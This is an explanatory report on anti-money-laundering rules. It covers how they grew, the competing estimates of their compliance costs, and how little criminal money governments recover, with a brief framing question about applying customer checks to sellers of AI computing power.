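# Why anti-money-laundering rules keep expanding despite weak measured results, and whether customer checks on AI computing power would follow

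## How anti-money-laundering rules work and how their scope has grown

Money laundering is disguising criminal proceeds as lawful money. Anti-money-laundering (AML) rules require businesses to help detect and prevent it. Official texts often use the term AML/CFT, which adds countering the financing of terrorism. In the United States, the central agency is the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that writes the rules and receives the reports businesses file under them. FinCEN's *History of Anti-Money Laundering Laws* divides laundering into placement, when the money first enters the financial system; layering, when transfers through many accounts obscure the trail; and integration, when the money comes back looking lawful.

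Banks, rather than the police, monitor accounts for signs of any of this, largely at their own expense, and report what looks suspicious. The United States built one of the oldest such systems, and most countries now run a version with the same main steps.

### One customer, from account opening to investigation

When a small furniture importer applies for an account at an American bank, the bank's staff begin with know-your-customer (KYC) checks. They identify the customer, verify its identity and judge the risk it poses. People can hide behind a company, so the bank must also check who owns and runs it. Holland & Knight's *FinCEN Proposes Changes To Customer Due Diligence Requirements For Financial Institutions* (2026) summarises the rule, which requires the bank to identify every individual who owns 25 percent or more of the company, directly or indirectly, plus one individual with significant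 responsibility for running it. The bank collects each person's name, date of birth, address and identification number.

The bank verifies these people's identities but does not have to establish independently that they own the company. According to the National Law Review's *FinCEN’s Proposed CDD Rule*, the bank may rely on the customer's word about ownership unless it knows of facts that cast doubt on it. A front man with a genuine passport can therefore pass the check.

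The bank then builds a risk profile of the customer. A neighbourhood bakery might rate low. An importer that takes cash and pays suppliers in several countries would probably rate higher, and the bank would ask it more questions and review it more often. The bank pays for the staff and software, and recovers what it can from customers and shareholders. Customers also have to complete paperwork and wait for the checks.

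Once the account is open, software checks its transactions for patterns that the bank has chosen as warning signs, such as money that arrives and leaves within hours, or payments that do not fit the stated business. The bank must also file a currency transaction report if the company pays in or takes out more than $10,000 in cash in one day, however innocent the reason. *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal programmes for Congress, describes how banks differ in handling smaller cash transactions that can add up to a reportable total. One large bank told the auditors that it records who is handling the cash from $500 upwards. Three other large banks interpret the same rules differently and do not collect this information below $10,000.

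Suppose the furniture company deposits $9,500 in cash on each of four consecutive days. No single day crosses the limit, but the software raises an alert. An alert means only that some transactions match a pattern, so an analyst at the bank reviews the account's history and risk profile, may ask the branch or the customer for an explanation, and either closes the alert with a note or escalates it for a decision. Splitting deposits to stay under the limit, known as structuring, is itself a federal crime.

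If the bank is not satisfied with the explanation, it files a suspicious activity report (SAR), a confidential report about a customer or transaction. For many transactions, the duty to file starts at $5,000, according to CU Times' *Credit Unions Encourage FinCEN to Raise Reporting Thresholds* (2026). The bank may not tell the customer that it has filed, and the law shields it from liability for filing. Congress strengthened both protections in 2001. In *Anti-Money Laundering*, a review of the American system, Judge and Kashyap, a law professor and an economist, see this change as favouring robust AML over transparency and privacy. Filing a SAR is not an accusation and does not freeze any money. The bank may keep the customer or close the account.

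Taxpayers bear the cost from this point on. FinCEN stores the report in a database that investigators can search if their agency has an agreement with the bureau. As of March 2023, nine federal agencies could also download the data in bulk into their own systems. An agent already investigating the furniture company's owner might search his name and find the report, or an agency might find a pattern in the data and open a case on someone it had never heard of. It is also possible that nobody looks at the report. FinCEN does not track what the nine agencies do with their downloaded copies, though the agencies must keep access logs.

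So the people who use the reports do not pay to produce them, and they may request information that they then rarely use. GAO's audit gives an example from the cash report, which has 57 fields. FinCEN added fields for gender and industry code because law enforcement officials said they would be useful in searches. When GAO surveyed the agencies years later, it estimated that about 60 percent rarely or never used the gender field and about 75 percent the industry code. Both fields are optional, but FinCEN expects banks to complete them if they have the information, and filers had entered a gender on 77 percent of forms.

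FinCEN has delegated the examination of banks to the banking regulators and of some other businesses to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the tax authority. Examiners check that the bank has internal controls, trained staff, independent testing and a named person in charge. Judge and Kashyap report that the IRS's supervision of money transmitters is far from effective outside tax matters, while banks face much closer oversight and spend more on compliance as a result.

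### Who has duties, and over which crimes

An obliged entity is any business that the law requires to carry out AML duties. Banks are the standard example, but the United States also requires many other businesses to run an AML programme. Mondaq's *FinCEN Proposes Fundamental Reform Of AML/CFT Program Requirements* lists casinos, broker-dealers, mutual funds, insurance companies, dealers in precious metals and stones, operators of credit card systems, and loan companies among them.

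Laundering also requires an earlier offence that produced the money, such as drug trafficking or fraud, known as the predicate crime. When a legislature adds an offence to the list of predicate crimes, it widens what every bank should look for without rewriting the banks' own duties. Drug crime dominated the early lists. Today's lists generally also include corruption, fraud, human trafficking and, in most countries, serious tax crime.

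The international standards come from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body founded in 1989. Its recommendations are not a treaty, but FATF grades countries against them and publishes the names of those with serious failings. Foreign banks then treat business from those countries with more suspicion, so even a government that cares little about laundering may want to avoid being named.

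FATF's standards are built around a risk-based approach. Countries and firms should assess their risks and put their effort where the risk is greatest, with simplified measures for low-risk customers and stricter ones for high-risk customers, according to The Regulatory Review's *Are Anti-Money Laundering Regulations Effective and Worth the Cost?* In April 2026, FinCEN proposed that banks direct more of their attention to higher-risk customers. It also acknowledged in the proposal that no institution can detect and report every potentially illicit transaction, as the National Law Review's *FinCEN Proposes Reforms to AML/CFT Program Requirements* notes. The $10,000 cash rule fits poorly with this approach because it applies to low-risk and high-risk customers alike.

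### How the scope grew

FinCEN's *BSA Timeline* pairs each early law with the problem it was meant to solve: large deposits of illicit cash in 1970, drug trafficking in 1986, and too little information about suspicious transactions in 1992. The main steps are listed below and are American unless marked otherwise.

- 1970: Congress passed the Bank Secrecy Act, which made banks keep records on their customers and report large cash transactions.
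- 1986: The Money Laundering Control Act made laundering a federal crime, banned structuring and told banks to set up compliance procedures.
- 1988: Congress extended cash reporting to car dealers and to people who handle property sales.
- 1989: The G7 governments created FATF, with drug money as its target.
- 1992: Congress authorised the Treasury to require SARs.
- 1994: The Money Laundering Suppression Act required money transmitters and similar businesses to register, and made it a crime to run an unregistered one.
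- 2001: After the attacks of September 11, the USA PATRIOT Act added terrorist financing and extended AML programmes to all financial institutions.
- 2003: FATF extended its international standards to lawyers, accountants and estate agents, although American law still leaves lawyers largely outside.
- 2013: FinCEN issued guidance that applied existing duties to cryptocurrency businesses.
- 2016: FinCEN required banks to identify the people who own their corporate customers, with effect from 2018.

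The 2001 expansion also changed what the rules were meant to do. Money launderers try to make the proceeds of past crimes look legitimate, whereas people who finance terrorism may use honestly earned money, such as a salary, to fund a future crime. Judge and Kashyap point out that Congress applied a system designed to find illicit gains to this very different aim. They add that banks had staunchly resisted customer due diligence requirements before the September 11 attacks, but that the requirements passed without meaningful resistance afterward.

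Judge and Kashyap call the history of these rules "a largely one-way ratchet", meaning that legislators and regulators add duties readily and rarely remove them. "Largely" is a fair qualifier, since regulators do sometimes drop planned duties. In October 2026, for example, FinCEN withdrew two long-pending proposals on cryptocurrency, as the National Law Review's *FinCEN Withdraws Proposed Unhosted Wallet and CVC Mixing Rules* reports, though this left existing duties unchanged.

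### The $10,000 threshold

Inflation has expanded one part of the system without anyone deciding to expand it. As of mid-2026, the Treasury had never raised the $10,000 cash threshold, so it now covers smaller amounts in real terms than when it was set. FinCEN's history attributes the threshold to the Act of 1970, but GAO traces it more exactly to a Treasury regulation of 1972.

Official price data give its present value. The Minneapolis Fed's *Consumer Price Index, 1913-* has an average index of 41.8 for 1972, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Price Index* (2026) puts August 2026 at 334.980. So the threshold, had it kept pace with prices, would now be

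$10,000 × (334.980 ÷ 41.8) ≈ $80,100.

This compares a yearly average with a single month, which makes little difference over 54 years. GAO's figure for 2023 was about $72,880. The present threshold buys about as much as $1,250 did in 1972.

GAO calculated that adjusting the threshold for inflation would have cut the number of cash reports by at least 90 percent in every year since 2014. In fiscal years 2014 to 2023, businesses filed roughly 167 million of these reports, and law enforcement agencies opened about 5.4 percent of them through FinCEN's search portal.

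That low figure does not by itself prove waste. Nearly all the agencies that answered GAO's survey used cash reports and considered them important. People search the database by name, so it can be useful even if they open few of the reports in it. The investigators' own behaviour and views are better evidence of excessive reporting. Agencies opened reports on grocery stores, petrol stations and convenience stores proportionally less often than those on other industries, and officials from the Secret Service, Homeland Security Investigations and the tax authority's criminal investigation division told GAO that they would support exempting more low-risk cash businesses.

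Some exemptions already exist, but representatives of large and regional banks said they seldom use them, because documenting an exemption takes more time and carries more compliance risk than filing the report. A bank breaks the rules if it wrongly exempts a customer, but not if it files a useless report.

In the AML Act of 2020, Congress ordered the Treasury to report by January 2022 on whether to adjust the thresholds, but the Treasury had not done so by July 2024. FinCEN officials blamed competing priorities, including other new tasks the Act had given them. A Senate bill from October 2025 would raise the reporting threshold to $30,000 and adjust it for inflation every five years, according to congress.wiki's *STREAMLINE Act*. Even $30,000 would be well under half of the threshold's 1972 value, adjusted for inflation. In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House panel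 that the administration was moving toward relaxing the reporting requirements, according to *Bessent Teases Higher AML Reporting Thresholds For Banks* (Hill, 2026).

### Growth without a measure of success

It is hard to say what these rules have achieved, partly because nobody has settled what would count as success. Cash reports make up about 75 percent of all filings under the Bank Secrecy Act, and GAO found that FinCEN had no performance goals for them. In a separate report described by The Regulatory Review, GAO concluded that the effectiveness of the agencies that fight illicit finance was unknown because they had no overarching joint goal and did not collect the information needed to judge it. The criminologists Mirko Nazzari and Peter Reuter, whose work The Regulatory Review also summarises, object that the usual measures, such as the number of SARs, count the system's own output.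 They see no evidence that laundering has declined or become harder.

None of this shows that the rules do nothing. Judge and Kashyap think the system is obviously better than having no AML rules, but find it much harder to say whether it is better than realistic alternatives. Over half a century, legislators and regulators extended the rules to more businesses and crimes and required more paperwork, and private spending on compliance rose too. The people responsible never agreed on how to tell whether the system was working.

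Some AI policy proposals would extend this approach to sellers of compute, the computing power (mostly specialised chips in data centres) that developers use to train and run AI systems. Under these "compute KYC" proposals, sellers would have to identify their large customers and, in some versions, report on them.

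## What compliance costs and how the estimates are made

Banks and other businesses subject to AML rules pay for compliance from the same wage, software and audit budgets as their other work, so researchers can estimate a national total only by asking firms what they spend or by calculating it from assumptions. Published totals for the United States range from under $5 billion to more than $35 billion a year.

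### Where the money goes

The closest look at actual spending is a September 2020 GAO review of 11 American banks and credit unions. GAO added up each institution's direct costs for staff time, software and outside contractors in 2018. The totals ran from about $14,000 at a small credit union to about $21 million at a bank with more than $100 billion in assets.

On average, customer checks took about 29 percent of compliance spending and reporting about 28 percent. Internal controls, audits and training took 18 percent, and software and general contractors 17 percent. Most of the rest went to keeping records of wire transfers and searching for names that law enforcement agencies had circulated.

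Much of this cost is staff time. Employees spent about half an hour collecting and reviewing information for a new personal account, and more than an hour for a business account. Customer checks cost an average of $15 per new account, ranging from $5 to $44. A currency transaction report took about 19 minutes and cost about $7.

The cost of each SAR varied far more, from $309 to $17,773. The bank with the highest cost filed only two that year, both about possible fraud involving older customers, and spent about 80 hours on each. The bank with the lowest cost mostly reported structuring and spent under two hours on each case.

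Monitoring accounts and investigating alerts accounted for about 83 percent of spending on suspicious activity reports (SARs), and completing and filing the form for about 7 percent. One community bank reviewed about 7,000 alerts in 2018, investigated 60 and filed nine reports.

Software cost between about $1,000 and $3.4 million a year at the ten institutions that used it. One of the two largest banks also paid about $300,000 to outside vendors, including one that provides an online tool for researching customers. All but the two largest institutions hired an outside auditor to test their AML controls, for about $14,000 a year on average.

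GAO did not count the cost of office space, sanctions screening or fines, although the federal government assessed about $5.2 billion for AML violations between 2009 and 2015. It also did not assess the quality of the banks' programmes, and it warned that 11 institutions cannot represent the whole industry.

### What a bank would spend anyway

A bank without any AML duties would still want to know who its borrowers are and look for fraud that could cost it money. The cost of the law is what the bank spends beyond what it would spend anyway, and almost nobody measures that difference.

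Some costs are easy to attribute to AML rules. No bank would file currency transaction reports if the law did not require them. Monitoring costs are harder to attribute, because the software that flags possible laundering may also detect a stolen account. The two 80-hour investigations at the small community bank concerned possible fraud, and the bank might have carried them out anyway. FinCEN's notice *Agency Information Collection Activities* proposes a cost survey that would have firms estimate how much of their spending is attributable to AML where it overlaps with something like fraud monitoring. Firms would still have to guess what they would have spent without the rules.

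A recent enforcement case gives a rough idea of how far below the legal standard a bank might choose to operate. According to The Legal 500's *Record Penalty Against Bank Of America* (2026), FinCEN found that the bank's management had focused on resourcing rather than on fixing weaknesses in its monitoring, and had probably saved hundreds of millions of dollars in compliance costs. When the bank finally made its monitoring more sensitive, it expected investigations to double and projected that it would need about 750 more people. At the largest banks, then, the law probably accounts for a great deal of compliance spending.

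### The LexisNexis surveys

The best-known global totals come from LexisNexis Risk Solutions, a data and analytics company that sells compliance products to the kinds of firms it surveys. It put the worldwide cost of "financial crime compliance" at $180.9 billion in *Financial Services Firms Spend $180.9 Billion on Financial Crime Compliance* (2020), then at $213.9 billion, then at about $274 billion for 2022. In September 2023, LexisNexis Risk Solutions (2023) announced a lower total, $206.1 billion. The company's sources disagree on the year of the $213.9 billion figure. The underlying study gives 2020, while the press release, *Global Spend on Financial Crime Compliance at Financial Institutions Reaches $213.9 Billion* (2021), gives 2021.

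LexisNexis Risk Solutions' *True Cost of Financial Crime Compliance Study* (2021) explains how the company reached that number. It surveyed 1,015 people who oversee compliance at banks, insurers, investment firms and asset managers. Their responsibilities included sanctions monitoring as well as AML, so the total is wider than AML from the start. The company then sorted firms by type and size and scaled up:

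national cost = sum over all classes of (average spending of surveyed firms in the class × projected number of firms in the class)

It also adjusted for firms with several compliance operations. The global figure is the sum of the national figures, so it covers only the countries in the study.

The method is reasonable in principle, but the samples are small. The study covered 26 countries, with an average of about 40 respondents in each. Dividing those respondents among four types of firm and two size classes leaves about five per group, so a couple of firms with unusually high compliance costs can change a national total by billions.

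The German result suggests that the sample may have been skewed. The study put Germany's costs at $57.1 billion and those of the United States at $35.2 billion, although the American economy is about five times as large and, according to the study, has more financial institutions. Larger firms averaged $51.6 million in Germany and $20.5 million in the United States. German firms may really spend two and a half times as much, but a skewed sample would produce the same gap.

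Changes in the list of countries also make the totals hard to compare over time. The $213.9 billion total included $12.1 billion for Asia-Pacific, which covered India, Indonesia, Singapore and the Philippines. For 2022, the International Chamber of Commerce reported a LexisNexis projection of $50.1 billion for the region, but this covered China, Japan, Australia, India and Malaysia, so only India was on both lists. If the global total included that projection unchanged, the region accounts for $38 billion of the $60 billion rise between the two editions.

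### Did costs fall in 2023?

Taken at face value, the global total fell by a quarter between 2022 and 2023, but LexisNexis also reported that costs had risen at nearly all the institutions it surveyed in 2023.

The regional figures make a real fall in global costs even less likely. Future Nexus' *Financial crime compliance a $57B task* (2022) puts the 2022 cost for the United States and Canada at $56.7 billion. Georgia CEO's *Study Reveals Annual Cost of Financial Crime Compliance Totals $61 Billion* (2024) gives the next edition's figure as $61 billion. Subtracting these from the global totals leaves about $217 billion for the rest of the world in 2022 and $145 billion in 2023, a drop of a third in one year. Yet the British figure also rose, from £34.2 billion to £38.3 billion, according to LexisNexis Risk Solutions' *True Cost of Financial Crime Compliance* (2024).

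A change in method or coverage is a much better explanation for the lower total. Forrester Consulting ran the 2023 survey online, with 1,181 respondents. The Asia-Pacific countries changed again, with LexisNexis Risk Solutions listing Singapore in place of Malaysia. The cost categories changed too. The 2021 study divided nearly all spending between labour and technology, with labour at 60 percent for larger American firms. Forrester's *True Cost Of Financial Crime Compliance* has four categories for the United States and Canada, with labour at 42 percent, technology at 32, infrastructure at 14 and outsourcing at 12. It is unclear which of these changes lowered the total most.

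LexisNexis Risk Solutions has adjusted for this kind of problem before. For its 2022 British estimate, the company surveyed 300 people and multiplied the average cost per firm by the number of firms in official business statistics. It also updated its method to allow for differences between the 2020 and 2022 samples in the assets firms managed. The correction was sensible, and it shows how much the estimate can depend on who responds.

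The surveys still have some value, because the people answering run compliance departments and should know roughly what they spend. But the series cannot show whether global costs rose or fell, and the company has a commercial interest in compliance looking expensive.

People also tend to drop the qualifications when they repeat the numbers. Mayer Brown's *FinCEN Issues Request for Information on AML Compliance Costs* (2025) cites a 2024 survey estimate that AML compliance costs more than $60 billion a year. This is apparently the $61 billion figure, which includes Canada and covers financial crime compliance more broadly.

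### The $4.8 to $8 billion estimate

Critics of the rules cite a much lower American figure. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, repeats an estimate that AML rules cost $4.8 billion to $8 billion a year. David Burton and Norbert Michel of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, published that estimate in 2016. Both organisations argue for cutting the rules back, yet their figure is far below the vendor's.

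GAO describes how Burton and Michel built it. They took official estimates of how many hours 13 AML requirements consume and priced each hour at $62, which gave about $1.5 billion. They then assumed that 10 to 20 percent of the country's 257,000 compliance officers work full time on AML, which added $3.2 billion to $6.4 billion. The lower figure is easy to reproduce with a working year of 2,000 hours:

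25,700 people × 2,000 hours × $62 ≈ $3.2 billion.

So at least two-thirds of the total depends on an assumed percentage, and the high estimate differs from the low one only because it doubles that percentage. Some costs may also be counted twice, since an officer who fills in the forms could appear in both parts of the total.

The estimate is probably still too low. Cato quotes a Wall Street Journal report that JPMorgan Chase alone had about 9,000 employees dedicated to AML. That would be 35 percent of all full-time AML staff in the low version of the estimate and 18 percent in the high version, which seems a lot for one bank, even if some of them work abroad or hold other job titles. The official hours may also be too low. Kim and Abele, writing on behalf of two associations of large banks about a proposed government survey, say the associations' members spend far more hours per SAR than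 FinCEN estimates. Burton and Michel call their total a significant underestimate because it leaves out lost business and higher prices for customers.

### Official surveys

Government agencies have recently started collecting their own figures. FinCEN announced its survey of non-bank businesses in September 2025. In April 2026, the Treasury narrowed it to a pilot among money services businesses such as money transmitters, according to Orrick's *Treasury requests comment on proposed voluntary survey of BSA/AML compliance costs* (2026). Trade associations will distribute the questionnaire.

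The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) proposed a separate survey of banks in January 2026. According to Orrick's *FDIC requests comments on proposed survey of BSA/AML compliance costs* (2026), the agency wants the results to inform possible deregulation. Both notices were requests for comment, so neither provided a national cost total.

These surveys will have weaknesses too, because participation is voluntary and the firms with the strongest complaints may be the most willing to fill in a long form about costs. The FDIC expects its survey to take banks 15,424 hours, at $140.65 an hour, for a total of about $2.2 million. That hourly rate is more than twice the one Burton and Michel used, and putting it into their calculation would raise their range to roughly $11 billion to $18 billion. The FDIC's rate is a decade newer and may reflect more senior staff, so the higher range is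 not a better estimate, but it shows how much the result depends on the hourly rate.

A narrower estimate comes from a 2017 survey of 611 community banks by the Conference of State Bank Supervisors and the Federal Reserve Board. AML rules accounted for about 22 percent of compliance costs, or $1.2 billion across the country's community banks. American Banker's *Community bankers say regulations no longer such big concern* reports a more recent share of 24.9 percent.

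### Why the numbers are so far apart

Part of the gap between estimates comes from counting different costs. GAO estimated one large bank's costs at about $15 million, while the bank's AML department had a budget of about $13 million. GAO included time spent by tellers and branch managers, which the department did not pay for. The department's budget included office space and computer depreciation, which GAO left out. Surveys that let each respondent decide what counts as a compliance cost will differ by much more than these two careful counts.

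The choice of firms affects the estimates even more. The highest-spending bank in GAO's sample spent $21 million. JPMorgan's 9,000 AML employees would cost about $1.1 billion a year at Burton and Michel's hourly rate, and a 2018 survey by the Bank Policy Institute, a large-bank lobby, found median spending of $600 million at banks with at least $500 billion in assets. A few very large banks may therefore account for much of the American total, and GAO's sample includes no bank that spent on that scale.

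Multiplying a survey average by the number of firms can also overstate what small firms spend. GAO reports that a 2018 LexisNexis survey found average spending of about $1.2 million at American institutions with less than $10 billion in assets. Nine of GAO's 11 institutions were below that size, and the largest of them spent about $434,000. In a country with 5,000 such firms, the LexisNexis average would give a total of $6 billion, while $434,000 per firm would give about $2.2 billion. Very small firms seldom have a dedicated compliance executive to answer a survey, so an estimate can easily leave them out of the average but still include them in the number of firms.

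GAO's percentages provide a rough check on the LexisNexis total of $35.2 billion for the United States. The three largest banks GAO studied spent an average of 0.6 percent of their operating expenses on compliance. If $35.2 billion were the same share of all American financial firms' operating expenses, those expenses would be about $5.9 trillion, more than a quarter of the country's GDP in 2020, which is not believable. Either the largest firms spend a much larger share than GAO's banks did, or the survey total is too high, and both may be true. Any ratio of compliance costs to recovered criminal money is uncertain for the same reason.

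### Why small firms pay proportionally more

AML costs ranged from 0.4 to 2.4 percent of operating expenses at the 11 institutions GAO studied, according to ABA Banking Journal's *GAO Estimates Bank Costs for AML/BSA Compliance* (2020). The average was about 2 percent at the three smallest and 0.6 percent at the three largest.

The reason is that the cost of some duties, such as independent testing, doesn't rise in proportion to a bank's size. A community bank with $401 million to $500 million in assets spent $14,765 on testing, which was 16 percent of its AML costs. The bank that spent $434,000 on AML in total paid $34,835 for testing, or 8 percent. The largest bank spent about $400,000 on testing, but this was only 2 percent of its AML costs.

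Software has a similar effect. In 2018, FinCEN sent banks 28 lists of names to search for. Ten of the institutions searched by computer, mostly in an hour or less per list. One small credit union checked each name by hand, which took about eight hours per list, or 224 hours over the year. The work accounted for about a third of its AML spending.

Other costs do grow with the business. When FinCEN began requiring banks to identify the owners of corporate customers, the same small credit union spent under $100 on preparations and opened one such account in 2018. The largest bank spent about $3.7 million and opened more than 36,000, or about $100 per account. Costs also depend on which customers an institution serves. One credit union filed 17,691 cash reports while another of similar size filed 42, because the first served money services businesses.

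### Closed accounts and refused customers

Banks can also save on compliance by avoiding certain products, places or customers. All but the largest of GAO's 11 institutions told the agency that they did this, partly to reduce compliance costs. At least six refused accounts to money services businesses. Five did not offer online banking or online account opening. One decided against opening a branch near a college campus because monitoring the many international students there would have been costly and risky.

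A bank that closes an account no longer has to monitor it, so surveys of compliance spending show a lower cost. They miss the effect on the customer, who has to find another bank, pay more or use cash. Most of the institutions GAO studied did not charge customers directly for AML work, although one credit union charged money services businesses a monthly fee for it.

Account closures are common where the risk seems high. GAO estimated that 80 percent of banks along the southwestern border (plus or minus 11 points) had closed accounts for AML reasons. GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2019) found that 40 of the 86 responding banks that served money transmitters had closed at least one transmitter's account for such reasons between 2014 and 2016. Neither figure shows how many customers lost their accounts, and some closures could be a benefit if the customers were laundering money.

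Others were almost certainly innocent. The Wall Street Journal, quoted by Cato, described charities working in Syria and Lebanon that lost their accounts, and organisations that carried cash abroad instead. Thomas Curry, then head of the agency that supervises national banks, acknowledged that account closures could drive legal and transparent transactions underground. That would hurt the customers and deprive investigators of the records the rules exist to create. Judge and Kashyap see a basic tension between effective AML, civil liberties and access to financial services. Nobody has credibly estimated the dollar value of this lost access, so the totals below exclude it.

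| Estimate | Coverage | Method | Author's interest | Year published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4.8–8 billion a year | US financial institutions | Official hours at $62 each, plus an assumed share of compliance officers | Burton and Michel, Heritage Foundation: favour cutting the rules | 2016 |
| $1.2 billion a year | US community banks | Survey of 611 banks | State and federal bank supervisors | 2017 |
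| $14,000 to $21 million per institution (0.4–2.4% of operating expenses) | 11 US banks and credit unions, excluding sanctions work and fines | Itemised direct costs for 2018 | GAO: audits federal programmes for Congress | 2020 |
| $213.9 billion a year | 26 countries, including sanctions work | Survey of 1,015 people, scaled up by type and size of firm | LexisNexis Risk Solutions: sells compliance products | 2021 |
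| About $274 billion a year | Global total, with a different set of Asia-Pacific countries | Survey averages, scaled up | LexisNexis Risk Solutions: as above | 2022 |
| $206.1 billion a year | Global total, with the countries changed again | Forrester's online survey of 1,181 people | LexisNexis Risk Solutions: as above | 2023 |
| $61 billion a year | United States and Canada | Part of the same Forrester survey | LexisNexis Risk Solutions: as above | 2024 |

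## How much criminal money is recovered, and the claim that costs are a hundred times larger

The best-known criticism of AML rules compares compliance costs with the criminal money that governments recover. Ronald Pol (2020), in *Anti-money laundering: The world's least effective policy experiment?*, concluded that businesses spend over a hundred times more on compliance than governments take from criminals. *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, quotes the round numbers behind this ratio. Each year, authorities intercept about $3 billion of the $3 trillion that crime generates, while businesses spend more than $300 billion on compliance.

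These three numbers produce two results:

recovery rate = money recovered ÷ criminal money generated = $3 billion ÷ $3 trillion = 0.1 percent

cost-to-recovery ratio = compliance spending ÷ money recovered = $300 billion ÷ $3 billion = 100

The recovery rate and the ratio of costs to recovered money both depend on the $3 billion figure, so an error in it would change both. An error in the $3 trillion figure would change the recovery rate but leave the ratio at 100.

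"Recovered" can also mean frozen, seized or confiscated. Freezing an account stops the owner from moving the money, seizing property puts it under the authorities' control, and confiscation (called forfeiture in American law) makes the state its owner. Suspects sometimes get frozen money back, so a rate based on freezing or seizure will usually be higher than one based on confiscation. Some estimates divide by all criminal proceeds, and others by only the part that criminals launder.

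### Where the estimates of criminal money come from

In February 1998, Michel Camdessus, then head of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), told a FATF meeting that laundering probably came to between 2 and 5 percent of world output. He also said that "we cannot guarantee the accuracy of our figures" and that FATF surely had better ones. People still cite his range. Pietschmann and Walker (2011) looked into its origins in *Estimating illicit financial flows resulting from drug trafficking*, a report for the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC), and noted that nobody had documented how the IMF arrived at it. The World Bank traces the range to a 1996 IMF working paper.

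FATF did have an estimate, but it was rough. FATF started from drug sales in the United States and Europe in the late 1980s, about $124 billion a year, and estimated that about $85 billion was available for laundering. It then assumed that drugs made up a quarter of all criminal proceeds and multiplied by four, which gives $340 billion, or 2 percent of world output at the time. If it had assumed that drugs made up half, the result would have been 1 percent.

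Between 1996 and 2000, FATF brought together national agencies, international institutions and outside experts to find a more scientific estimate. Peter Reuter, who worked on the final study, later acknowledged that the attempt had failed, mainly for lack of data. He and Edwin Truman wrote in 2004 that the available methods gave no more than a rough indication of the order of magnitude.

People still cite the numbers anyway. In June 2026, The Regulatory Review repeated a UN estimate that criminals launder $800 billion to $2 trillion a year. Those amounts are 2 and 5 percent of $40 trillion, so they seem to come from applying the IMF's range to a world economy much smaller than today's. World output had already reached $58 trillion by 2009.

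Pietschmann and Walker tried to improve on the range by combining the results of many earlier studies. Their best estimate was that crime generated 3.6 percent of world output in 2009 (range 2.3 to 5.5 percent), or $2.1 trillion, and that 2.7 percent (range 2.1 to 4 percent), or $1.6 trillion, was available for laundering. The laundering figure falls within the IMF's range, but this is weak confirmation because the estimates they reviewed include the IMF's and FATF's.

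The national studies they reviewed also depend heavily on assumptions. Fraud, including tax and social security fraud, makes up 73 percent of a Dutch estimate for 2003. The researchers assumed that the authorities discover 5 to 10 percent of such fraud, and that range alone moves the fraud figure from €7.7 billion to €15.5 billion. In Italy, a business association put organised crime's drug income at €60 billion for 2009, while drug researchers' estimates of the whole Italian drug market ranged from €6.3 billion to €11.4 billion. An Australian estimate of criminal proceeds fell from 2.8 percent of national output for 1998 to 1.5 percent for 2003, mostly because the researcher revised his figure for fraud.

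Including tax evasion changes the estimate even more. American criminal income in 2000 was about $224 billion without it and $779 billion with it. To extend estimates for rich countries to the whole world, Pietschmann and Walker also had to allow for crime being larger relative to the economy in poorer countries. One adjustment they considered multiplied the result by 1.4.

They acknowledged all this and advised readers to treat the totals with caution. Their estimate suggests that the annual sums run to a trillion dollars or more. It cannot show whether criminal proceeds rose or fell after a new AML law, because a change of 20 or 30 percent would fall within its range.

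### What governments recover

Many governments don't publish a usable figure for how much criminal money they have recovered. This part of the fraction should be easier to measure, since governments should know how much they have taken.

Pietschmann and Walker found $3.1 billion in seizures connected with money laundering, for 2010 or the latest year available. Dividing this by $1.6 trillion gives the UN's recovery rate of about 0.2 percent. But the $3.1 billion came from only 38 of the 62 countries they examined, and more than 80 percent of it was from North America. The calculation therefore divides a mostly North American total by a worldwide estimate, and counts any seizures in the other 24 countries as zero.

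Their American figures allow a better-matched calculation. At least $2.5 billion of the seizures took place in North America, and the report puts American criminal income in 2010 at about $300 billion, excluding tax evasion. If nearly all those seizures were American, the United States recovered about 0.8 percent of that income. Including tax evasion would raise the income to more than $1 trillion, and the same seizures would then be 0.25 percent of it or less.

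Europol, the European Union's police agency, estimated in its 2016 report *Does Crime Still Pay?* that EU countries confiscated about 1.1 percent of criminal proceeds. This is close to the 0.8 percent for the United States but seems to be more than five times the UN's rate. Much of the gap with the UN's rate probably comes from missing records in other countries and different definitions of criminal proceeds.

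More recent figures don't settle how much is recovered. Public Accountant's *How effective is AML regulation at reducing money laundering?* quotes an undated Europol statement that puts confiscation at about 2 percent. If that is newer than the 2016 report, the European rate may have almost doubled, though a change in the estimate of criminal proceeds could also explain the increase. FATF (2025) published guidance on asset recovery in November 2025 and said that more than 80 percent of jurisdictions had low or moderate effectiveness at it. The Royal Gazette's report on the guidance cites an Interpol and UNODC estimate that governments confiscate less than 1 percent of criminal proceeds. *Igniting Global Asset Recovery*, from the British security think tank the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), also treats 1 percent as a level the world has yet to pass.

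Compliance Week's *FATF focus on criminal asset recovery points to a more investigatory role* cites FATF for a higher estimate, that authorities intercept 1 to 2 percent of a $4 trillion black economy. That would be $40 billion to $80 billion a year. The American federal government, by far the largest contributor to the UN's count, took in $4.5 billion from forfeitures in 2023. For even the low end to be right, other governments would have to recover at least $35 billion between them, which seems unlikely.

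Recovery rates also differ a lot between countries. They range from 0.1 to 3.3 percent of criminal funds in Pol's own comparison, in ACC Docket's *“Almost Completely Ineffective” Money Laundering Regulations*.

All these rates are far below those for drugs. Pietschmann and Walker note that authorities seize more than 20 percent of the world's illicit opiates and more than 40 percent of its cocaine. The comparison is a little unfair, because cocaine is illegal wherever police find it, while prosecutors usually have to connect money to a crime. Low recovery rates alone don't show whether the rules are badly designed or badly implemented. Pietschmann and Walker blame poor implementation in some countries and think the international rules are adequate. Pol calls the habit of blaming banks for bad implementation "a convenient fiction" and suspects that the basic design is at fault.

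### Reconstructing Pol's figures

Pol's $3 trillion is consistent with the UN's estimate of 3.6 percent of the world economy, which was about $83 trillion in the late 2010s. Pol's figure therefore has all the weaknesses of the UN's percentage, but they don't affect the ratio of 100.

The $300 billion looks high, because the highest of the LexisNexis global totals was about $274 billion. The 2020 total of $180.9 billion, published in the same year as Pol's paper, would give a ratio of 60.

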